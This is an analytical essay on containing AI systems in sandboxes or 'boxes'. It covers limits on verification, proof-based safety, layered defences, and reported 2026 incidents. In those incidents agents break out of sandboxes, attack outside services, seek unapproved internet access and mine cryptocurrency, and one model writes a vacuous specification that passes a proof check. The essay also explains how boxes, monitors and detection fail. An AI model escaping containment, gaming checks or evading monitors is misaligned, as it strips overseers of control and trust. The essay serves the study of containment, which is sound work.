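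An approximate checker with a small error rate blocks fewer programs, but that rate only describes how the checker does on a particular population of programs. Pérez-Acle drew 2.2 million random programs, of which only 1.6% were unsafe, and a test that ran each one for 128 steps caught every unsafe program whose status was known. A program written to defeat the test could wait until step 129 to do anything unsafe. A search process that keeps trying programs until one gets past the checker is selecting for the checker's errors, and a long search can find a gap that only one candidate in a million can use. For a box, it therefore matters more whether the checker errs by blocking safe programs or by passing unsafe ones than how often it errs.

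### Stopping an action without predicting it

According to Alfonseca and colleagues, strict containment requires simulating the machine's program to find out what it will do. But a sandbox can run a program without predicting its behavior and block the forbidden action if the program attempts it.

The impossibility proof itself relies on isolation working. It assumes that the program T can't harm anyone, whatever it calculates, because it runs in isolation. The harm comes only from the routine that runs after T, and the proof assumes that a superintelligence can already perform an operation of that kind, which is the ability that people who build boxes are trying to remove.

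Stopping an action can also take less computation than predicting it. With a time limit, whether a program will do harm is decidable, since one can run it in isolation for the whole period and see what happens. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is never wrong must take roughly that long on some programs. In the proof, which adapts Turing's, a program runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what it predicts, so any verdict that arrives before the time is up is wrong. Running the program in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden action would take about as long as checking it.

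The finite size of real computers makes little practical difference. A machine with m bits of memory has only 2ᵐ states, so in principle one could examine them all, but any useful machine has far too many. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, reach a similar result for AI agents. If an agent has limits on its running time, its context and the values it handles, deciding whether it is safe becomes possible but remains intractable in the worst case.

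Interception works only if the machine enforcing it can recognise the forbidden action. A sandbox can detect that a program is opening a file or sending a message, but not whether a piece of advice will later lead somebody to do something disastrous. When the output is a program that people intend to run elsewhere, they have to predict what it will do, and the theorem applies to that prediction.

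It also applies to filters that try to recognise dangerous code. Franco and Gershenson count every program that behaves like a known dangerous one as dangerous, however it is written. There are infinitely many such rewritings, and no filter can catch them all without also blocking something harmless. A blacklist of known programs will miss some of them. A list of approved programs will block them all, provided that everything on it is safe, but nothing new can run until somebody approves it.

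### Choosing what to run

The theorem is about all programs, but a builder has to run only one. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), draws a comparison with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers routinely reason about what specific code will do. In the set of three programs, someone who wants a greeting can run A without thinking about Goldbach's conjecture.

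Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this reply. They say that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software meets its requirements, works only for highly restricted classes of programs, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change can't be restricted in that way. CSER answers that the builders could design even a very capable AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary subprograms, because the problems people want solved aren't arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but people choose what to work out for reasons that others can often follow.

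CSER's answer applies to an AI designed in that way, but current agents write and run their own code. Franco and Gershenson show that settling on one agent doesn't solve the problem if the agent has a sufficiently general tool. In their example, the agent runs the tool on the user's input and, if the tool finishes, requests a dangerous program. The agent never changes, yet if its tool can run any program, no procedure can determine for every input whether the agent will make that request. The builder therefore has to choose an agent that people can reason about.

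Nobody would knowingly build that agent, because the dangerous step is in plain view and the builder could delete it. CSER similarly says that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. But training, rather than a programmer, sets a neural network's weights, and researchers can interpret only a little of the result. Engineers' record with code they wrote themselves is therefore weak evidence about what anyone could prove about a network. The difficulty of interpreting networks may be the most serious obstacle in practice, but it doesn't follow from Turing's theorem, and better methods would reduce it.

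Verification is harder still for a system that rewrites itself. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that a verifier could check one fixed system on fixed hardware, though this might take enormous resources. But under broad conditions, no algorithm can tell for every self-modifying system whether a safety property will survive the next modification. Having a second AI supervise the first doesn't help, according to the paper, because a supervisor able to understand a general AI would be one too and would need its own supervisor. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

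That conclusion is stronger than the theorem, which again concerns all systems at once. Suppose a chess program can rewrite its strategy in any way, but a separate filter that it can't alter passes on only legal moves. A proof about the filter covers every strategy the program will ever have. Where no such filter is possible, people can stop the system after each change and check the new version before letting it continue. Gumbau Mezquita includes this among the available compromises, and it takes more time but doesn't reduce safety. The paper also says that no general theorem can settle whether a particular system will become unsafe.

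### Programs that come with a proof

A cautious checker blocks any program it can't clear, so it is more useful when it can clear more programs. One way to help it do so is to make the supplier of a program prove that the program follows the rules. In proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s, a program arrives with a mathematical proof that it obeys a stated rule, and the computer runs the program only if the proof is valid. Finding a proof can take years, but checking one is mechanical, since each step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules.

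In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose making mathematical proof the basis for controlling artificial general intelligence. Computer chips, the factories that make them, DNA synthesisers and drones would run only programs with a valid proof of safety. A terrorist who asked an AI for a virus would then face a separate check at every stage, from designing the molecule to spreading it.

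Proof is attractive because nobody has to trust its author. Even the most powerful AI can't prove a false theorem, so a valid proof is just as good when it comes from a hostile system. An AI might flatter or wear down a human gatekeeper, but not a proof checker. Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect to prove much about neural networks directly, because the networks' inner workings look too messy. They suggest using networks to discover knowledge and algorithms, then having AI rewrite what the networks learned as ordinary code with a proof attached.

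Melo and colleagues draw a similar lesson from Rice's theorem. Since no procedure can certify the safety of an arbitrary AI once it is built, they would build systems from parts already proved safe, combined in ways that preserve the proof. They add that such a system should always halt. An ordinary neural network already does, because each run performs a fixed amount of calculation. In principle one could then test every possible input, but even 300 bits, about 37 characters of text, allow some 10⁹⁰ inputs. As a practical alternative, they propose adding a judge, a program that checks each of the network's outputs and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default, so that every output released meets the judge's criteria. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining the judge.

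Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out what a guarantee needs when the system acts on the physical world. It has three parts:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

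For the controller of a chemical plant, the world model would describe how the valves affect the pressure, and the specification might require the pressure to stay below a limit. The verifier would have to show that no sequence of sensor readings allowed by the model leads the controller to exceed that limit. Dalrymple and colleagues think that testing alone can't give this kind of assurance, because testers may miss a serious fault and a deceptive system may behave differently under test. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

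A guarantee of this kind doesn't require understanding the AI. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove a property of the box, which is a layer of ordinary software that receives requests from an agent's model and carries them out. They show that this layer performs only permitted actions, whatever the model requests. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof, because the proof makes no prediction about the model.

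The method was applied to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, with the agent limited to four types of request. A proof checker confirmed that the agent could read files only inside its own workspace, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a set number of steps. A more intelligent model would face the same restrictions. The guarantee is weaker when the permitted requests are broader. If one of them is "run this command", the proof guarantees almost nothing about what the command may do.

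### Routes outside the model

A proof is about a mathematical description of a machine, and the machine may do things that the description leaves out. With the evolved radio, for example, a valid proof based on the circuit diagram could have shown that no outside signal reached the circuit, because the diagram leaves out the copper tracks' ability to act as an aerial. The tracks would still have picked up radio waves from the computers nearby.

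Moon and Varshney acknowledge that their proof assumes that everything the agent does to the outside world passes through the verified layer. Faults in the programming language, the operating system or the hardware could break that assumption. Moon and Varshney mention a Linux flaw that went unnoticed for nearly a decade, and they therefore recommend running the verified layer inside a conventional sandbox. The theorem about the boxed myopic agent similarly assumes that nobody tampers with the computer.

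A proof can also fail to cover several systems acting together. Franco and Gershenson show that agents that are provably safe on their own can behave unsafely as a group. OpenAI's agents used access that the company had given them to turn a service for installing software into a message board. A layer like PocketFlow's, with that service on its approved list, would have enforced its policy perfectly and still allowed every request, because the policy would have contained nothing about messages between agents.

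Dalrymple and colleagues try to deal with the problem by requiring the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate what could happen. A cautious model of Layzell's board would allow for any signal on any piece of copper. Nobody could then prove that the circuit was isolated, which would have been the right result. Overestimating works for uncertainties that the modellers know about, such as the strength of a signal, but it doesn't help with a kind of effect that nobody has thought of. Lampson faced the same difficulty in listing covert channels.

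Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the proofs down to the operating system and the hardware. Each extension closes some escape routes, but a proof about a physical chip relies on some theory of how silicon behaves. The proof of seL4, an operating-system core that they cite as a great achievement, assumes that the hardware doesn't fail.

Moon and Varshney argue that the match between a proof and the running software doesn't get worse as the AI becomes more capable. That is true, but a more capable system may be better at finding the places where the two differ. If a proof has ruled out every escape route within its model of the system, any route that a search still finds must lie outside that model. The proof is still worth having because it gives engineers a list of assumptions to examine, test and protect by other means, instead of a whole system to worry about.

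### When proofs become cheap

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro divided producing proof-carrying code into four tasks: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing code that meets it, and proving that the code does so. They called the last two "the two really hard steps". People had managed both for the seL4 microkernel, but only with "gargantuan effort". Tegmark and Omohundro wanted humans to keep control of the specification, with help from AI, and expected AI to take over the other three tasks.

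In 2026 AI systems produced machine-checked proofs of important mathematical results, and have begun to do the same for software. Moon and Varshney had Anthropic's Claude models write the specification, the formal model and the proof for their agents. The proof checker accepted every finished proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the software. This greatly weakens the objection that formal verification is too laborious for all but small, critical programs.

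The achievement in mathematics applies only partly to AI systems. Mathematicians already agree on the statement of a famous conjecture, so once a computer has checked a proof of it, little remains to argue about. For an AI system, somebody first has to write the statement to be proved, and a proof of the wrong statement can look just as good.

This happened in Moon and Varshney's own tests. They knew that an AI might write a specification that merely described what the software already did, so they had the model write the safety property without seeing the code. For comparison, they also ran versions in which it could see the code. Three automatic checks screened the results. One confirmed that the specification was well formed, and the other two damaged the proof to make sure that it then failed.

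One of the two test agents looked up documents in a way that the standard template for safety properties didn't cover. When the model could see the code, it left the relevant record in the template empty. The safety property required every entry in the record to be permitted, and an empty record meets that requirement whatever the agent does. The specification passed all three checks and the proof was valid, but nothing restricted the agent's actions. Moon and Varshney suggest also checking that each safety property applies to something that can happen. That would catch empty records, but a property can still be wrong when the record has entries.

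Asking an AI for a program that provably meets a specification is itself a search, scored by the proof checker. A reliable checker rejects false proofs, which removes one source of error in the score. The specification is another source, as Sims's formula was when it rewarded tall creatures for falling over. When proofs are easy to produce, the search can try many more programs against the same specification, and is more likely to find one that meets the specification as written but defeats its purpose.

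How serious this is depends on what the specification has to express. Tegmark and Omohundro think it is quite easy to state formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, unlike a requirement such as "don't drive humanity extinct". Dalrymple and colleagues say that "harm" and "cause" are hard to formalise, although theoretical proposals exist. Many of the rules a sandbox enforces are the easier kind, because they concern files, network connections and memory. AI-written proofs could therefore make sandboxes much more reliable before anyone can specify what a harmful answer is. They would offer less protection against output that people read and act on, since Moon and Varshney's method doesn't cover whether an answer is truthful or manipulative.

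## Does every box fail once the optimiser is capable enough?

Turing's theorem leaves room for a box that works, and cheap proofs may make one easier to build. But most people who distrust boxes have never relied on the theorem. Their argument is about a contest between a box and systems that keep getting better at finding ways out:

1. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and more access to the world, so a boxed system usually has a reason to leave.
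2. A capable optimiser with a reason to leave will look for openings.
3. The people who build the box must close every opening, while the system needs only one.
4. Nobody can close a route that nobody has thought of, and a system more capable than its designers will think of routes they have missed.

If all four premises hold, every box fails once the optimiser inside it is capable enough. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) argues more broadly that no method can fully control advanced AI. The paper concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and treats boxes as temporary measures at best. Yudkowsky's strongest claims concern the fourth premise. He expects a superhuman AI to talk its way out, and Babcock and colleagues report his speculation that such an AI could infer much of how the world works from a very small amount of data.

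Yudkowsky has also warned against giving up too early. In a passage quoted by Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky says that "impossible" can mean either that there is a mathematical proof from stated axioms or that "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy wants a proof, but the four premises can support only the second meaning, because each is a generalisation about systems and engineers that may have exceptions. Yampolskiy answers that nobody has rigorously shown the control problem to be solvable either, and that where human extinction is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety". That is a good reason for caution, but a box that fails once in a thousand years is far better than one that fails every week, so it matters how far each premise holds.

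### What a boxed system could want outside

An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues as a means to something else. In a 2008 talk, Omohundro (*AGI-08 Talk*, 2009) explained the idea with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play while switched off, so it will try to stop people from switching it off. More computing power would improve its play, so it will try to get more, breaking into other machines if necessary. It has no malice, but its goal gives it no reason to avoid harming others. In the paper behind the talk, *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) calls these tendencies drives and expects them in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted".

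Chess programs have played better than any human for decades, and none has resisted being switched off. They choose only among moves on the board. Omohundro's argument covers systems that choose actions in the world by how likely those actions are to achieve the goal, and a program's skill at chess doesn't determine whether it is such a system.

The agents of 2026 are closer to that kind. *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026), a news report from July, mentions a model that developers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba were working on in March. The model had connected to an outside server without permission, and the developers found it trying, on its own initiative, to mine cryptocurrency. The report also quotes Jeffrey Ladish, director of Palisade Research, which tests AI models for security risks. He thought that OpenAI's model had escaped "before it even had a plan of what to do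 with internet access", and called a model's pursuit of freedom almost predictable, because freedom helps it pursue its goals.

METR's transcripts, published a month later, suggest that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how the scorer worked. They sought access to complete one task, which fits Omohundro's reasoning, but they weren't collecting power in case it was useful later. The Alibaba case looks more like the chess robot, though it's unclear from the report what the model would have done with the money.

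Some goals give a system little reason to leave. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists a few odd ones, such as using as few resources as possible. It also describes two AIs with the same goal, where the weaker might destroy itself to leave the stronger in charge. Goals that are quickly satisfied are more practical. Danaher's summary for the IEET gives Bostrom's figures for a system that wants secret codes, which its keepers hand over one at a time. Each code provides 99% of the satisfaction still available, so after three codes only a millionth of the original total is left. If misbehaving carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next code, and cooperating carries less than 1%, the system does best to cooperate.

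The weak part of this scheme is the 2%, which depends on the keepers catching the system misbehaving often enough. A system that expected to seize all the codes unnoticed would do a different calculation. The first premise is therefore a fair default for systems that plan in the world, and designers can weaken it only by shaping the system's goals.

### Looking for a way out

According to Omohundro, an intelligent system whose goals call for some change "will treat any barriers as problems to solve". He meant barriers that stop a system from rewriting itself, but the same reasoning applies to the walls of a box.

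However, looking for a way out takes time and risks detection, so a system with an easier way to reach its goal may never try. The 2026 record supports this. Nearly all the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed on their message board were ones its models had never solved, and many had no solution. Removing impossible tasks would probably prevent many attempts with little effort. It would help less with a system that has an open-ended goal, such as earning as much money as possible, which it can never finish inside the box.

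The third premise is the familiar asymmetry between attack and defence. Suppose a box has 1,000 possible openings, and its builders close each one with a reliability of 99.9%, independently of the rest. The chance that they have closed them all is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so 63% of such boxes have at least one hole. Raising the reliability to 99.99% brings that down to about 10%. Building a simpler box with ten possible openings brings it down to 1% without any improvement in workmanship.

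One of the better arguments for boxes is that software flaws are finite in number, and a correct repair removes a flaw for good, however clever the system that might have used it. Yampolskiy accepts that people can verify the source code of a fixed program for noughts and crosses, and calls such a program "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". Even Babcock and colleagues, who doubt that any sandbox will hold a superhuman intelligence, think it is probably feasible to find and fix every flaw that is easy enough for a human to find.

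*论AI从沙盒中逃逸的必然性* ("On the inevitability of AI escaping from the sandbox"), an essay published in October 2026 by the Chinese technology site TMTPost, argues that defenders can never finish securing a sandbox. Its reasoning is that an optimiser's search space is always larger than the space the defenders have constrained, and that the optimiser keeps searching the rest. It is plausible that the search space is always larger, but the extra space need not contain a way out. A pocket calculator accepts far more sums than its makers ever tried, and none of them connects it to the internet. Intelligence helps a system find openings that exist, but whether one exists depends on the box. The essay's argument works best for large, complicated sandboxes, which almost certainly have an opening.

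In one way, the asymmetry also favours defenders, because an escape usually takes several steps and they need to notice only one. If a system has to get through five stages, each with an independent 50% chance of detection, it gets through unseen about 3% of the time. Defence is also far from hopeless outside AI. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, puts the worldwide damage from cyberattacks in the trillions of dollars a year but still calls it largely manageable, because defenders find many flaws at least as soon as attackers do.

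Defenders may keep up only while the two sides are about equally skilled. *Option control*, an essay on limiting what an AI is able to do, calls it "worryingly plausible", though not fully obvious, that only a superintelligent agent could stop another one. If so, the defenders need an AI as capable as the one in the box and a reason to trust it.

### Noticing in time

Some people find the off switch reassuring enough. *Superintelligence 13* quotes two of them. The science writer Brian Clegg suggested that people could shut down the power station that supplies the AI if necessary. The technology writer Kevin Kelly saw the matter as an engineering problem, in which people correct an AI if they dislike its decisions, and remarked that no AI had yet made a decision its creators regretted. That is no longer true after the incidents of 2026, although OpenAI responded much as Kelly expected, by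 stopping its models and changing how it trained them.

An off switch works only if somebody uses it in time. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an agent reached the internet from a training sandbox in September and ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. By then, OpenAI had drawn its lessons from the Hugging Face attack. For comparison, 15 outside systems ran the malicious package from one of Anthropic's tests within about an hour of its publication.

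The effect of detection is easy to underestimate. Suppose a system tries again and again to get through one layer of a box. Each attempt succeeds with probability s, and each failed attempt leads the defenders to stop the system with probability d. The chance that it gets through before they stop it is

s / (s + (1 − s)d)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (s) and there is no detection, the system always gets through eventually, after 100 attempts on average. If the defenders catch one failed attempt in ten, its chance of ever getting through falls to about 9%, and if they catch half, to about 2%. Three such layers in a row would let it through about once in 1,300 cases at the lower detection rate and once in 129,000 at the higher rate. Babcock and colleagues give a related reason for combining layers with alarms, which is that alarms keep a system from accumulating progress over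 time.

These figures assume that someone acts on the alarm. OpenAI's staff saw the first message board in May but left the agents running. The figures also assume that a system can't tell a safe attempt from a risky one. A planner that works out its route before acting is more likely to succeed on each attempt, and its few failures give defenders less to notice.

### Routes that nobody has thought of

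The evolved radio is the standard support for the fourth premise. Bostrom gives a similar example, in which a computer with no transmitter sends radio signals by moving electrons around inside its processor. In his summary for the IEET, Danaher asks how many readers had thought of that problem before he pointed it out. Babcock and colleagues cite security expert Bruce Schneier's well-known maxim that anyone can invent a security system that he himself can't break. A box's designers can't easily tell what they have missed, so Babcock's team wants years of review by independent experts.

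The agents that escaped in 2026 used ordinary software flaws, and in several cases the testers had left the network connected. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, writes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) that when OpenAI rebuilt its sandbox in July, it did not repair a flaw in the Linux operating system that had been public for weeks. This supports the third premise more than the fourth, since the defenders had failed to close known openings. But it is only weak evidence against the fourth, because a system that can escape through a known opening has no need to discover new physics.

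### What the system doesn't know

A system can use an escape route only if it can work out that the route exists. *I’ve updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* argues that two measures together could leave a system with no information about its surroundings. First, the sandbox would run programs deterministically, without access to a clock, a network or random numbers, so that nothing outside could affect the computation. Second, the designers would supply only data that would have been just as likely if the AI's makers had been octopus-like beings in a universe with different atoms. Games of Go that a program plays against itself meet this condition. Occasional hardware errors would remain, but they are random, so the system could learn nothing from them. According to the post, the probability of information leaking into such a system is zero, and the restrictions should not reduce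 its performance.

Even a program given no information about the machine it runs on could learn something about it by provoking hardware faults. *The AGI Containment Problem* mentions that some computations can cause such faults. They depend on the machine and on what the program is doing, so they aren't pure noise. Better hardware might prevent this, and withholding information is a sound approach for a program that learns Go. The greater difficulty is that a system trained only on Go data can do little besides play Go.

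A less extreme version withholds only the most useful information, such as psychology books, security manuals and personal details about the staff. Babcock and colleagues think this is more practical than keeping secrets in an ordinary product, because the researchers control everything the system learns from. Bostrom doubts that people can tell which data are harmless, since a set of facts that looks narrow may imply a good deal about other subjects. Yudkowsky thinks a system could infer a lot from very little data, but Dileep George, a cofounder of the AI company Vicarious, has argued that acquiring knowledge takes a great deal of gradual observation. How much a system could infer is a less urgent question for language models, which learn much of the sensitive information from human writing before anyone boxes them.

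### The arithmetic of layers

No single mechanism is reliable enough, so nearly everyone who designs boxes recommends using several. *The AGI Containment Problem* proposes nesting them in layers, so that the system can attack an outer layer only after it has broken through the ones inside it.

Suppose there are three layers, and each fails once in 100 tests. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

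0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or once in a million. Now suppose that the layers also share a flaw, which lets a system through all of them once in 1,000 tests. The total becomes

0.001 + (0.999 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.001001

The shared flaw now accounts for 99.9% of escapes. Adding a fourth layer as good as the other three would reduce escapes by only about 0.1%, while halving the likelihood of the shared flaw would nearly halve them.

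Layers can fail together without sharing a flaw if the same capable adversary attacks all of them. The figure of one in 100 is an average over the tested systems. Suppose that 99% of systems can't get through any layer, and the other 1% are skilled enough to get through all of them. Each layer still fails once in 100 tests, but all three now fail together just as often, so the second and third layers add nothing. The table compares this with a milder case.

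| Three layers, each failing about once in 100 tests | Chance that a system gets through all three |
|---|---|
| The layers fail independently | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| The layers also share a flaw that appears once in 1,000 tests | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 2% of systems are skilled, and get through each layer half the time | 1 in 400 |
| 1% of systems are skilled, and get through every layer | 1 in 100 |

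Testing each layer by itself would give almost the same result in all four cases. To tell the cases apart, the developers have to test the whole box against one capable adversary. The averages also go out of date, because each new generation of models puts more systems in the skilled group.

The other kind of dependence comes from shared infrastructure, because different sandboxes often run on the same operating system and chips. *The AGI Containment Problem* identifies the graphics processors that AI needs as a particular concern, since they share memory with the host computer but lack the protections that ordinary processors have. Babcock and colleagues therefore want dissimilar layers, such as restrictions in the programming language combined with restrictions in the operating system.

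OpenAI's service for installing software was a shared component of this kind. According to Green, it was the only connection out of the sandboxes the company allowed, so when the agents got control of it, the barrier around them and the barriers between them failed together. The people who run a box are also a shared component. If one tired team answers the alarms from every layer, its mistakes affect all the layers. A system that persuades the team to release it doesn't need to break through any of them.

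### Unplugging the network

Physical isolation adds a different kind of layer, since a flaw in a sandbox's software can't reconnect a cable. It is also easy to check. Someone looking for a cable would have been more likely to notice that Irregular's test machines were online. For a hacking evaluation, the testers could copy the software the models need onto local machines and disconnect those machines from the network. Babcock and colleagues accept that this is possible under laboratory conditions.

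The critics have two technical objections besides the one about trustworthy tests. Sourbut notes that attackers can sometimes breach isolated systems with ingenuity or a little assistance. Babcock and colleagues warn in *The AGI Containment Problem* that a computer's radio emissions vary with what it is computing, so a boxed AI could send a signal by adjusting its calculations. Shielding against this exists, but hardly anyone outside the military uses it. Neither objection shows that isolation is useless. A faint radio signal achieves nothing unless somebody nearby is listening for it, whereas an internet connection reaches billions of machines.

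The burden on developers is a more serious problem. People buy agents to search the web, run programs and work with other people's systems, and a model has to practise this work to learn it. Removing the network also breaks tasks unless somebody carefully builds a substitute for everything missing. One such broken task, involving a spreadsheet, led one of OpenAI's agents to attack the package service. The 2017 guidelines warn that in a competitive field, anyone who accepted heavy restrictions would fall behind. *The AGI Containment Problem* describes the most rigorous schemes, proposed by Christiano and Yampolskiy, as too burdensome for competitive projects.

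Part of the disagreement disappears once people specify which stage of development they want to isolate. A company can reasonably disconnect a hacking test that lasts a few days, particularly when it has switched off the model's safeguards. Isolating months of training on realistic tasks would be far more expensive. After release, isolation is not an option, because the developer is selling the model to customers who need the connection. By then, the earlier isolation has been useful only if the tests revealed what the model would do outside it.

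### Boxes for systems that have no wish to leave

How reliable a box has to be depends on what it contains. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a determined system would escape a box, and a 1% chance that the developers have unknowingly built a determined system. If the two are independent, the chance of a deliberate escape is one in 1,000, even though the box is mediocre. The box still has to prevent accidental escapes, since evolved programs have left their sandboxes without having any goal. But a system that isn't trying to leave won't search for gaps, hide its failures or return to a gap it found by chance.

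Multiplying the two probabilities of failure understates the risk if the failures are correlated, and they may be. A system capable enough to deceive the people who test its motives is also more likely to find a flaw in the box, so the alignment work and the box could fail together.

Most authors therefore treat boxing as a supplement to alignment. Bloom and Multicore write that long-term boxing of an AGI is "not regarded as likely". Bostrom recommends boxes only as an aid during development. In an article excerpted in Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), he says that people can't expect to keep a superintelligence locked up forever, "or even for a short time". A box is thus useful mainly before an AI becomes superintelligent. *Option control* is slightly more hopeful, saying that limiting a superintelligence's options deserves careful study even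 if shaping its motives also turns out to be necessary.

Boxing can also help with alignment itself. *How do we align an AGI without getting socially engineered* proposes training a system towards alignment while it is still in the box. According to the post, whether this is worth the risk depends on how much the researchers can learn through the channel they leave open, how capable the system is and how secure the box is. Capability grows during training, so a box that was secure enough at the start may not be by the end.

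Boxing and value learning can work against each other. A system that learns what people value needs information about people, and Babcock and colleagues point out that the same information would help it manipulate them. They hope that some set of facts might let the system learn values without enabling manipulation, but nobody has identified one. Until someone does, developers who choose value learning have to give up most of the protection that comes from the system's ignorance and strengthen the rest of the box.

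Shaping a system's motives isn't a simple remedy either. Omohundro considers giving a system a kind of revulsion at changing its own code, and expects it to get round this by building a separate program to do what the revulsion prevents. Banning one action, whether the ban is built into the system or imposed from outside, leaves the reason for the action in place. Containment becomes easier only if the system's main goal gives it little reason to leave.

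### Positions since July 2026

The disclosures of that summer shifted the debate from imagined superintelligences to products that people use, and observers disagreed about what the breakouts showed. O'Brien (2026), in *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, argues that they reveal flaws in evaluations rather than rogue models. Ladish thinks they show that nobody knows how to control these models reliably, since the models understood that OpenAI did not want them to break out and did so anyway. TMTPost considers escapes inevitable but distinguishes crossing a boundary from losing control, and relies on detecting an escape quickly and shutting the system down. Sourbut notes that models have already broken out of sandboxes and into other people's systems, but that full escape is still hypothetical. He thinks confusing these with full escape could make people overreact in some ways and be complacent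 in others.

If O'Brien is right, well-run evaluations should contain the models they test. An escape from a sandbox with no configuration mistakes, where monitors were running and people answered the alarms, would count against that view. The model that spent an hour finding a flaw to submit its speedrun result is a partial example, because the sandbox had been enough to stop earlier models. The September escape may be another. Green writes that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest internal model that month after catching an agent using an outside chatbot. This is probably the case Stan reports.

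Evidence against Ladish's position would come from capable models that knew of an opening, had a strong reason to use it and consistently left it alone. Anthropic's research model did stop when it realised its target was real, but that was one model in one run.

The TMTPost essay says that a single counterexample would refute its claim. But the claim is that escape happens sooner or later, so a box that has held for ten years might still fail. A convincing counterexample would have to be a proof that a particular box can't be escaped, or a box that held until its operators shut the system down permanently.

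A long record without escapes gives supporters of boxes less evidence than it seems to, although one escape is enough to show that a box can fail. If a model completed 141,006 runs, the number that Anthropic reviewed, without escaping, one could be 95% confident that its true escape rate was below about one in 47,000. This bound would apply only to that model on those tasks. *The AGI Containment Problem* suggests putting a security researcher in the AI's position in a mock box to see how far they get. If they get out, the box is too weak, but if they don't, a more capable system might still succeed.

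Both sides could learn more from having successive models try to escape the same box and repairing every flaw they found. If each generation kept finding flaws that the previous one had missed, the fourth premise would look strong. If models stopped finding flaws in the box but kept getting better at finding them elsewhere, that would be the best evidence so far that a box can run out of flaws.
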